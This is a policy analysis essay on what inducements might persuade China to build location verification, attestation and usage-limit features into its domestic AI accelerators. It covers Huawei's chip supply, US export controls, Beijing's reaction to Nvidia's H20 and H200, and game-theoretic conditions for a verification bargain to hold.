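# What Might Persuade China to Build Governance Features into Its AI Chips

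## What would China be asked to build into its chips, and why would it want something in return?

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run artificial intelligence models, such as Nvidia's graphics processors or the Ascend line from the Chinese company Huawei. A governance feature is a function in or attached to such a chip that lets someone check or limit where the chip is or what it computes. The United States can require these features on accelerators that American companies sell abroad, because it can refuse the sale. It can't require them on China's own accelerators, which would have them only if Beijing chose to add them. Since 2024, researchers have proposed that every country able to make AI chips add the features, so that rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They have worked out much of the engineering but have given less attention to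 what China would get for agreeing.

Interest in chips comes from the difficulty of telling permitted AI computations from prohibited ones. Nuclear safeguards, the inspection and accounting measures that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, can rely on measuring enrichment, because power stations need uranium at low enrichment and weapons need it at high enrichment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in an AI data centre would find no physical trace separating a permitted computation from a prohibited one. The accelerators look much the same whether they are serving a chatbot or training a model that an agreement forbids. Cameras and power meters outside the chips provide partial evidence, but the most direct evidence of a computation is on the chip that performed it.

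### Who makes China's accelerators

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, the package that people call a chip has two main components. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and supply it fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Both sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Manufacturers print the circuits by lithography, which uses light to project patterns onto silicon. The older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

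Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes a growing share of their logic dies. Export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad, keep SMIC from getting the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI's figures put SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume, and XMC, a smaller firm, is further behind. Huawei's domestic rivals include Cambricon and Hygon, which sells both accelerators and server processors. Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips, and Tom's Hardware observed that SMIC would have to shift capacity between important customers, including Huawei, to meet it.

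For 2025 Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascends. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, and the memory in them comes from several places:

| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
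| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei is further behind Nvidia in computing power than in number of chips. Those 1.5 million Ascends are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that began shipping in 2022, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

Much of Huawei's production so far has also relied on foreign parts that it may not be able to get again. SemiAnalysis, a consultancy, estimated Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made logic dies at more than 2.9 million, according to The Decoder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that Huawei obtained over 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity to take over as that stock ran down, so the logic dies look replaceable. Foreign high-bandwidth memory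 (HBM) is harder to replace. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and calculates that relying on Chinese-made HBM alone could leave Huawei at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028.

Huawei is speeding up its chip releases. In September it announced two chips for 2027, the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the 960DT, the training version, is now due three quarters early, and that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up with demand. A company that cannot fill its orders has little commercial reason to redesign its chips to satisfy foreign inspectors.

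### What the features would let another state learn or prevent

Related technology is already in everyday use. The iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorised applications, an example given by the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) in a December report on "hardware-enabled mechanisms", the usual name for governance features in this literature. Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres for signs of compromise. The proposals for AI chips adapt such methods to four tasks.

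Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away (nearer 1,000 if the signal runs through optical fibre). The method sets only an upper limit on distance, since a slow reply may mean a distant chip or a congested network. It has worked in demonstrations on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). Another state could use it to confirm that declared chips are still near their declared data centre, but not to learn what they compute.

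Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from a chip about its identity, its software or its work. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign, for example, a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it. A foreign inspector could use this to match chips to an inventory and to detect modified software. The other features depend on attestation because an inspector could not trust a location reply or usage report that anyone could forge.

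Whether these statements can be trusted depends on the chip's keys and circuitry, which are called its root of trust. Anyone who can copy the keys can forge the statements, so American officials would doubt a root of trust that Huawei alone had built, and Chinese officials would doubt one from an American company. Many AI chips can already sign data, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but it is unclear how well they would resist a determined attacker. Secure signing might require new chips, and the paper estimates that it would take one to three years.

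Workload reporting covers what a chip has been doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists what a developer could prove about a training run: how much computation and data went into it, how large the model was, which evaluations the developer ran and how the model scored. Alternatively, the developer could confirm only that the run stayed within an agreed limit. A state could use such reports to check whether a rival was complying with a cap on large training runs, but not to learn the rival's intentions. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches software for vulnerabilities, which does the same computation whether a defender or an attacker is using it.

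Usage limits restrict what a chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it holds a valid cryptographic licence. If the licences expire and the issuer declines to renew them, the chip stops working. Other designs would block training runs above a threshold, or disable a chip that is too far from a trusted server. Aarne and Petrie distinguish limits that follow a fixed ruleset, which binds every user equally and predictably, from discretionary limits, which let some party restrict or shut down particular devices. This is probably the most important distinction for Beijing, because a discretionary limit with a foreign licence issuer could let a rival turn off Chinese data centres.

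### Enforcing export controls and verifying an agreement

The same chip feature can help enforce export controls or monitor an international agreement. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) focus mainly on export controls. They examine methods, feasible within about a year, for confirming that exported chips stay in authorised places, that the buyers are legitimate and that nobody uses the computing power for prohibited ends. They add that these methods could also help monitor future international agreements. The political requirements for the two uses differ a lot, however. When a government enforces its own export controls, it decides what to check, the seller designs the mechanism, and the buyer can only accept or refuse the chip. Aarne and Petrie accordingly note that hardware for enforcing unilateral export controls need not be internationally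 trustworthy.

Two states verifying an agreement would each have to trust reports from chips the other had made. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body settle on a common design, oversee the factories, keep a registry of chips and fabrication plants, and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors sampled one device in a thousand and a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). If the countries could not agree on a design, each might supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two outputs differed.

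Selective deployment, or putting the agreed features on only some chips, such as exported ones, gives evidence only about those chips. Chips made before the features were introduced would also lack them. SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder imply that Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascend chips over 2024 and 2025. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a census of such existing chips and then retrofitting some of them.

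Because China makes its own chips, it could also leave any such agreement by going back to producing them without the features. Aarne and Petrie argue that if the existing chips had a ruleset built in, this would happen gradually enough for others to react. China's ability to leave creates what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

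### Where American leverage stops

American chip controls on China began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. It revised the definition of a controlled chip in October 2023 and added controls on HBM in December 2024. Rhodium Group describes the Biden administration's strategy as "freeze-in-place", an attempt to secure the widest possible lead over China. That administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set up worldwide licensing for accelerators, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In August 2025, the risk-analysis company RANE (2025) reported, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. The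 newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, tightens controls again. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that would give Chinese-headquartered companies remote use of more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. Ten days later, according to Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

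Nearly all of this works by withholding a sale, and so does the main American bill on governance features, the Chip Security Act. Under the text on file with the House Rules Committee (2025), the Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require that covered chips have a location verification mechanism before they are exported. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists timed replies to a trusted server and periodic on-site audits among the acceptable methods. In July 2026 the bill looked likely to enter the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on the site of the Office of Senator Banks. If it passes, a chipmaker that does not comply would lose its foreign customers. But American officials have no point at which they could withhold a licence for an Ascend chip that Huawei designs, SMIC makes and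 a Chinese cloud company installs.

In May 2025 Washington warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate export controls, on the theory that American processes and equipment had gone into their design and production. It then softened the warning, dropping a reference to the use of Huawei chips "anywhere in the world" (Fortune, 2025). The warning aimed to suppress the chips, and even that led Beijing to complain publicly that Washington was undermining their trade truce. Threatening to cut off legal sales of Nvidia chips would not do much either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's market share in China has fallen to zero, according to a Tom's Hardware article on Huawei's chip revenue.

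The United States and its allies still have control further up the supply chain, in memory and manufacturing equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten name SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the world's producers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China's CXMT is some way from matching them. Washington could make governance features a condition of buying the memory and equipment that would help Huawei build more Ascend chips, though it cannot make them a condition of buying the chips themselves.

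### Who has proposed it, and whether anyone has offered

The proposal to put governance features on all advanced AI chips, whoever makes them, goes back at least to January 2024, when CNAS (2024) sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. That August, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" designed from the start for use between states. The fuller version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) combines a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate processor that verifies claims about how the accelerator is used, or enforces rules on that use. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set those rules. Aarne and Petrie wrote that the parties to a verification agreement would ideally include all states capable of producing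 AI chips, and therefore China, and that each would equip at least a significant fraction of its data-centre chips.

Some later proposals go further. Article VII of a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require existing chips to be retrofitted and let an international council deactivate chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. But when Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, they found on-chip verification in only four and kill switches in only four. On-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations each appear in seven. A treaty could rely on inspectors and registries first and add chip features later, which weakens any claim that an agreement is impossible unless Beijing accepts those features.

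These proposals come from researchers and advocates. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the 2025 work on flexible guarantees, which is about as close as any government has publicly come to making such a proposal. No government has openly offered China anything in exchange for governance features on Chinese chips. The nearest real bargaining took place in August 2025, when the 15% arrangement with Nvidia and AMD traded export licences for money. That same month, Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its HBM controls as part of a trade deal, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times story. Beijing had named something it wanted, and the Trump administration had shown that it would bargain over chip controls, but governance features did not figure in either account.

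### What Beijing would give up, and what it might get

Without something in return, the features would harm China more than they helped it. They would make its chip use less secret. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them; about 1.12 million of the untraced chips were in Chinese hands. Location checks and workload reports would give a rival much of that missing information, possibly including what China's military and security services run. Usage limits would also create a risk that a foreign power could shut the chips down. The features would make the chips more expensive, too. Aarne and Petrie think that security components adding 5% or even 10% to the cost of a chip would be tolerable, but they had no particular country in mind, and Huawei is already some four years behind Nvidia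 in performance and short of parts.

China would therefore need an inducement, meaning a benefit offered in exchange for a change of policy. There are six main candidates. The US government could grant some by issuing licences, while others would require changes to American chips or depend on buyers in other countries.

- The United States could relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, the input that most limits Ascend production today.
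- It could allow sales of chipmaking tools, or of parts and servicing for tools that Chinese factories already own.
- It could fold the features into a wider trade deal covering tariffs and China's exports of rare earths.
- It could offer reciprocity, with both sides accepting the same or equivalent features and limits. A cap on the largest training runs would probably bind American companies first, since they have far more computing power.
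- China might accept the features to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe that would hurt both countries, even if Washington paid nothing.
- Huawei might gain export sales, if foreign buyers came to prefer chips that can prove where they are and what they are running.

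## How has Beijing reacted to controls built into chips?

No government has offered China a bargain over Chinese chips, so the closest thing to evidence of what Beijing would want from one is how it has reacted to American chips. Chinese officials have objected sharply to American plans to build location tracking into those chips, and they have limited how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies may import. These reactions are hard to interpret, because Beijing would have done many of the same things whether it feared the features or simply wanted to protect Huawei.

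### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", or hidden ways around security controls, in its H20 AI chip. Nvidia had weakened the H20 to satisfy American export rules. In its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator alleged serious security problems but described no particular flaw. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions on exported chips and claimed that AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

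The regulator did not name the experts, but American proposals of this kind were easy to find. In January 2024, CNAS suggested letting the manufacturer or a regulator control a chip's operating licence, partly so that they could act against an owner who had obtained the chip in breach of export controls. A Chinese security official could fairly read that as a plan for a foreign off switch. The proposal was not evidence that the H20 had such a switch, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

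A week before the summons, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". Five days after the summons, a senior American official confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips for that purpose, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). DW's *消息人士：美国在AI芯片货物中暗装定位追踪器* ("Sources: US secretly installs location trackers in AI chip shipments", 2025) then cited sources who described trackers in consignments of Dell and Super Micro servers. A tracker in a shipment differs from a feature in the chip, but the report would hardly have reassured anyone in Beijing who was unsure whether to believe Nvidia.

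The summons was legally mild. According to Geopolitechs, a summons is not normally a penalty, and any fine for a company would likely be no more than 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review, which the regulator had already used against the American memory maker Micron. Micron's review opened in March 2023, and the company failed it seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure, who are mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, then had to remove Micron's products, and private companies became wary of them too. Nvidia was also under a formal antitrust investigation, which a different Chinese regulator had opened in December 2024, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips*. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times thought similar security probes might extend to other American chips.

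State media continued to press Nvidia in August. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, published an article claiming that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown" of Nvidia chips. The article concluded that buyers could choose not to buy a chip that was neither advanced, safe, nor environmentally friendly, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025). A commentator in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wanted "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to Arab News' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

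That demand for proof put Beijing in the position an American inspector would be in with an Ascend chip. The regulator, too, had asked Nvidia for what Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) calls "proof materials". Chinese officials wanted evidence of what a foreign chip could not do, and they did not trust its manufacturer enough to accept a plain denial. So they don't seem to object to the idea of one state demanding evidence about another's chips.

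### From warnings to import limits

Over the same few weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work by state enterprises or private companies. A firmer measure in November 2025 required new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) attributes this to two anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force with no end date.

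The H200, a much better chip than the H20, was a harder test of the policy. After the Trump administration agreed to license it for approved Chinese customers, Beijing imposed its own limits. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report in The Information that by July 2026 officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited quantities for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference (running trained models), officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

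By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation that month, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October, so its share of the Chinese market, which Huang had earlier called zero, was above zero this autumn. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress gave no reason for the halt. Beijing's import limits are an obvious possible reason.

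The 600,000 chips that China is leaving in a Hong Kong warehouse would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. This is because an H200 has the same logic die as an H100, with more memory. Chinese companies want the chips. One person told Reuters that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year before. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow.

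China gives something up when it withholds approval, so doing so is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than its spokespeople's statements. But it is mainly evidence of concern about dependence. Reuters attributes the limits to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, and its reports do not mention tracking or shutdown functions in the H200. If those features had been Beijing's chief worry, it would be odd to allow the chips for training, where a foreign off switch could do some of the most expensive damage.

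The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, offers a simpler explanation in a 3 December commentary, summarised in EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026). It argues that Beijing wants Nvidia out of the Chinese market in the long run but needs its chips for now. This is an outsider's inference about Chinese motives, but it fits well with how officials have rationed the chips. They have approved H200s for training, where Chinese chips don't yet match them, and have reserved inference for domestic suppliers where possible.

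### How self-reliance lowers the value of a foreign offer

The import limits are part of a wider policy of replacing American technology. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Chinese planners were drafting a five-year programme worth about $295 billion for a national network of AI data centres, with 80% of the technology to come from China. The same month, the industry ministry published guidelines on AI and communications infrastructure, with goals to 2030. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences expected "secure and self-reliant data centers" to make AI cheaper to adopt, according to *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (Global Times, 2026).

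Companies are adjusting too. Chen (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reported that when SenseTime released its new model SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November, more than ten Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon, had hardware ready to run it the same day. The model's name suggests that it is small by current standards, and running it is much easier than training a frontier model. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) said that the latest American rule could disrupt supplies in the short term, and that the damage would depend partly on domestic manufacturing capacity. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, also found that computing power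 was constrained and that the industry was adapting.

All this reduces the value of what Washington can offer. Any offer to supply chips will be worth less to China as Huawei's chips become able to do the same job. Beijing must also consider that Washington might change its mind, as it did over the H20. Suppose the United States promised five years of supplies, and Beijing saw a 30% chance before each year's delivery that the deal would be cancelled. Beijing would then expect to receive slightly less than two years' worth (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵ ≈ 1.94).

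Imported chips can also reduce sales for the companies that Beijing is trying to build up, which use the revenue to fund their next designs. The loss is probably small for now, because Huawei cannot meet existing demand, but it will grow if Huawei's production catches up.

These factors reduce the appeal of finished accelerators most. Beijing has already turned many of them away when Washington asked for no governance features in return, so more H200s would be a poor inducement. Memory and manufacturing equipment would suit Beijing's policy better, because Huawei and SMIC could use them to make more Chinese chips. Beijing would still weigh the sales that Chinese memory and equipment makers might lose.

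### Which objections would survive a Chinese design

Chinese complaints about American chip policy tend to mix fears of foreign access to Chinese systems, worries about secrets and resentment of American rule-making. A bargain would have to address each separately, because letting Huawei design the features would remove much of the fear of foreign access but very little of the worry about secrets.

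The fear of access, that someone abroad could use a chip to shut down a Chinese system or take data from it, dominated the H20 affair. Ten days before the summons, according to Geopolitechs, the Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might use backdoors to switch on cameras and microphones or to collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use "controllable" domestic chips and operating systems. The word "controllable" implies that a control function in a chip may be acceptable if China holds it. If Huawei designed a location or attestation feature and generated its keys, the feature would not give any American company access.

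Some risk of foreign access would remain even if Huawei designed the circuit. A foreign licence issuer, or an international council with a kill switch, could still stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie's fallback of paired security processors has a related weakness from Beijing's point of view, since the American processor could lock a Chinese chip by producing a different result from the Chinese one. Inspectors would also need to study a Chinese security processor closely before they trusted it, and any flaw they found would be useful to an attacker.

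Secrecy is a separate concern, because the features disclose information even when they work as intended. A truthful location report from an Ascend chip would reveal a military data centre just as well as one from an Nvidia chip. A better root of trust would make this worse for Beijing, since the Americans could be surer that the report was true. The H20 notices' emphasis on government and security work suggests that Beijing would most want to exempt users in those areas, who are also the users Washington would most want to check.

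Industrial secrets raise the same difficulty. In late October CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), a Russian report on China's plans to restrict technology exports, said that the limits would cover fields from chip design to autonomous AI agents. Foreign customers could still use Chinese AI services through the cloud. If Beijing tightens its hold on chip designs, it is unlikely to give foreign inspectors the Ascend's blueprints. Verification schemes that take apart sample chips would also expose SMIC's manufacturing and perhaps Huawei's suppliers. An inspector who opened an Ascend containing smuggled memory could probably tell who had made the memory.

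Chinese official statements object most often to American rule-making, usually in response to export controls in general. When the United States extended its licence requirements to chips bound for five more countries in November 2026, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called this economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's laws beyond its borders (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", but also called for a return to consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

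Officials had used similar language earlier in the year. In June a commerce ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls in the name of national security (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026). In July the Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the Chip Security Act and two other bills by complaining of damage to global supply chains. The embassy remarks quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) do not mention the Act's location checks. Officials evidently have a stock response to American chip measures, so their use of it is little evidence of how much any particular measure bothers them.

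A Chinese design would not by itself answer this complaint. If Washington wrote the requirement and Huawei implemented it, Beijing would still be accepting an American rule on its own chips. Who negotiated the requirement, and whether Nvidia's chips had to meet it too, would matter much more than who designed the feature. American standards, like American laws, are a somewhat sensitive subject in China. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes Washington as tightening its review of chip exports while packaging American technology, infrastructure and "even security standards" for foreign markets. An attestation standard drafted by American companies could easily look like part of that effort.

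### How little is known about what Chinese leaders want

Chinese experts have often commented publicly on Nvidia but have said very little about using chips to verify an international agreement. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, defended the H20 summons as consistent with international practice. He thought a proven backdoor would badly damage Nvidia, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). Wang was discussing the benefits of domestic infrastructure, and the Fudan article analyses American policy. These comments are all about American products or Chinese industry, so they leave open whether any of these people would support a feature on Ascend chips if Nvidia's chips had to carry the same one.

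What experts say in official media is also a poor guide to what they advise in private. An academic who thought that the H20 fears were exaggerated, or that China should propose its own verification scheme, would have had little reason to say so to a state newspaper during a dispute with Nvidia. Xi Jinping's view of governance features is not publicly known, and it is unclear which part of the government would most influence a decision. The Ministry of State Security has reason to care about access and secrets, while the industry ministry may care more about Huawei's output.

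The H20 affair can be read in at least two ways. Chinese security officials may have taken the American proposals seriously and acted when those proposals moved into government policy, which would fit both the timing and the text of the summons. Or the security complaint may have been a convenient way to steer buyers towards Huawei. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose after the American cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick publicly called it a fourth-best chip whose sale could help to curb Huawei's growth. Beijing then went on restricting the H200 for reasons that seem to have had little to do with backdoors.

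Both motives were probably present, but which was stronger matters for a bargain. If Beijing sincerely feared foreign access, Chinese-made keys and a fixed ruleset that no outsider could change would address that fear, and Beijing might ask for less in return. If it mainly wanted to promote its own chip industry, these safeguards would achieve little, and it would judge an offer by how many more chips Huawei would be allowed to make.

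## What does a bargain need in order to hold?

Whatever Beijing's real motive in the H20 affair, any offer to it would have to meet the same two conditions. Each side must prefer the deal to having no deal, or it won't sign. After signing, each side must do better by keeping the deal than by breaking it, or the deal won't last. In symbols, for China and the United States separately:

D > N

pF ≥ T

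D is what the deal is worth to a side if both sides keep it, and N is what that side would have without a deal. T is the extra gain from breaking the deal, for instance by training a forbidden model on undeclared chips. F is the value of the future benefits the side would lose if the other side ended the deal in response, and p is the chance that the other side notices the breach and acts on it. A side that cheats gains T and loses F with probability p, so it has no reason to cheat if pF is at least T.

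A bargain can collapse even if the offer is generous enough to make D much larger than N. If China received everything on the day of signing, its F would be zero from then on, and even a small T would make cheating worthwhile.

The value of p depends on political will as well as detection. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, China would face a low p even under perfect monitoring.

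### The commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), sets out the standard account of why deals that both sides want can still fail. Because war is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach it. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may face a commitment problem, because no higher authority can hold either side to the settlement.

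Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. In a chip deal, the wronged side usually could. If China stopped answering location checks, the United States could stop deliveries the next day, so the threat of losing F would give China some reason to comply. The exception would be a breach that gave one side a decisive lead in AI before the other could respond.

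In Fearon's argument, this kind of distrust arises even though the two governments know each other's motives perfectly, because one of them will later gain by reneging. Friendly assurances at a summit would therefore do little to make a chip bargain hold unless they came with terms that changed T, F or p.

The problem is worse when the thing conceded is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both had wanted to avoid. Chipmaking tools are a similar concession. Once Chinese factories had them, Beijing would need less from Washington and could demand more next time, whatever it had intended when it signed.

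Fearon adds that this can lead to war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden, large change in power. If the two sides can divide the concession finely enough, they can adjust as they go. Memory chips can easily be split into monthly shipments, but a single advanced lithography machine can't be delivered in parts.

### Why states refuse inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments so often reject more inspection, even though it could help prevent cheating. Inspectors who can tell whether a state is complying will usually also learn things their own government could exploit, such as where the state's defences are weak. The inspected state therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to reassure its rival without endangering its own security.

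Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that might monitor it. If m is the chance that monitoring would detect secret arming, a deal is possible only when some level of monitoring satisfies

L ≤ m ≤ H

A deal can hold only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't expose so much that the other side would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. Deterring cheating takes a higher chance of detection if a state could arm quickly or if success would shift the balance of power a lot. The inspected state can safely allow less monitoring if the inspected sites also hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the two sides could make the monitoring as good as they needed.

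In Iraq, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspecting it would have helped his enemies find him, and he kept obstructing inspectors after he suspended the programmes. American and Soviet negotiators avoided this problem in their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They gave up on "anytime anywhere" inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

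Coe and Vaynman support their theory with cases from three quite different periods. The theory's weak point is that the danger from inspection is hard to measure except through officials' statements, and officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can cite the risk of espionage.

A bargain covering Chinese data centres looks difficult. Coe and Vaynman expect closer monitoring to be necessary where a military capability resembles a civilian one, and a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one. They also expect inspection to be more dangerous for a state that, like China, conceals a lot about its economy and armed forces. Governance features might help by raising H. A chip that reported only whether a training run had stayed under an agreed limit would serve the same purpose as the missile sensor and expose less than a foreign inspector on site.

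An international inspectorate that both sides trusted could also share only its verdict. But Chinese negotiators could fairly point out that the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

### Benefits that flow and benefits handed over once

Suppose Washington offered Beijing either monthly shipments of high-bandwidth memory or a set of chipmaking machines delivered all at once, and Beijing valued the two equally. A year later, Washington could still stop the memory shipments, but the machines would already be in a Chinese factory, and Washington could withhold only any parts and servicing they still needed.

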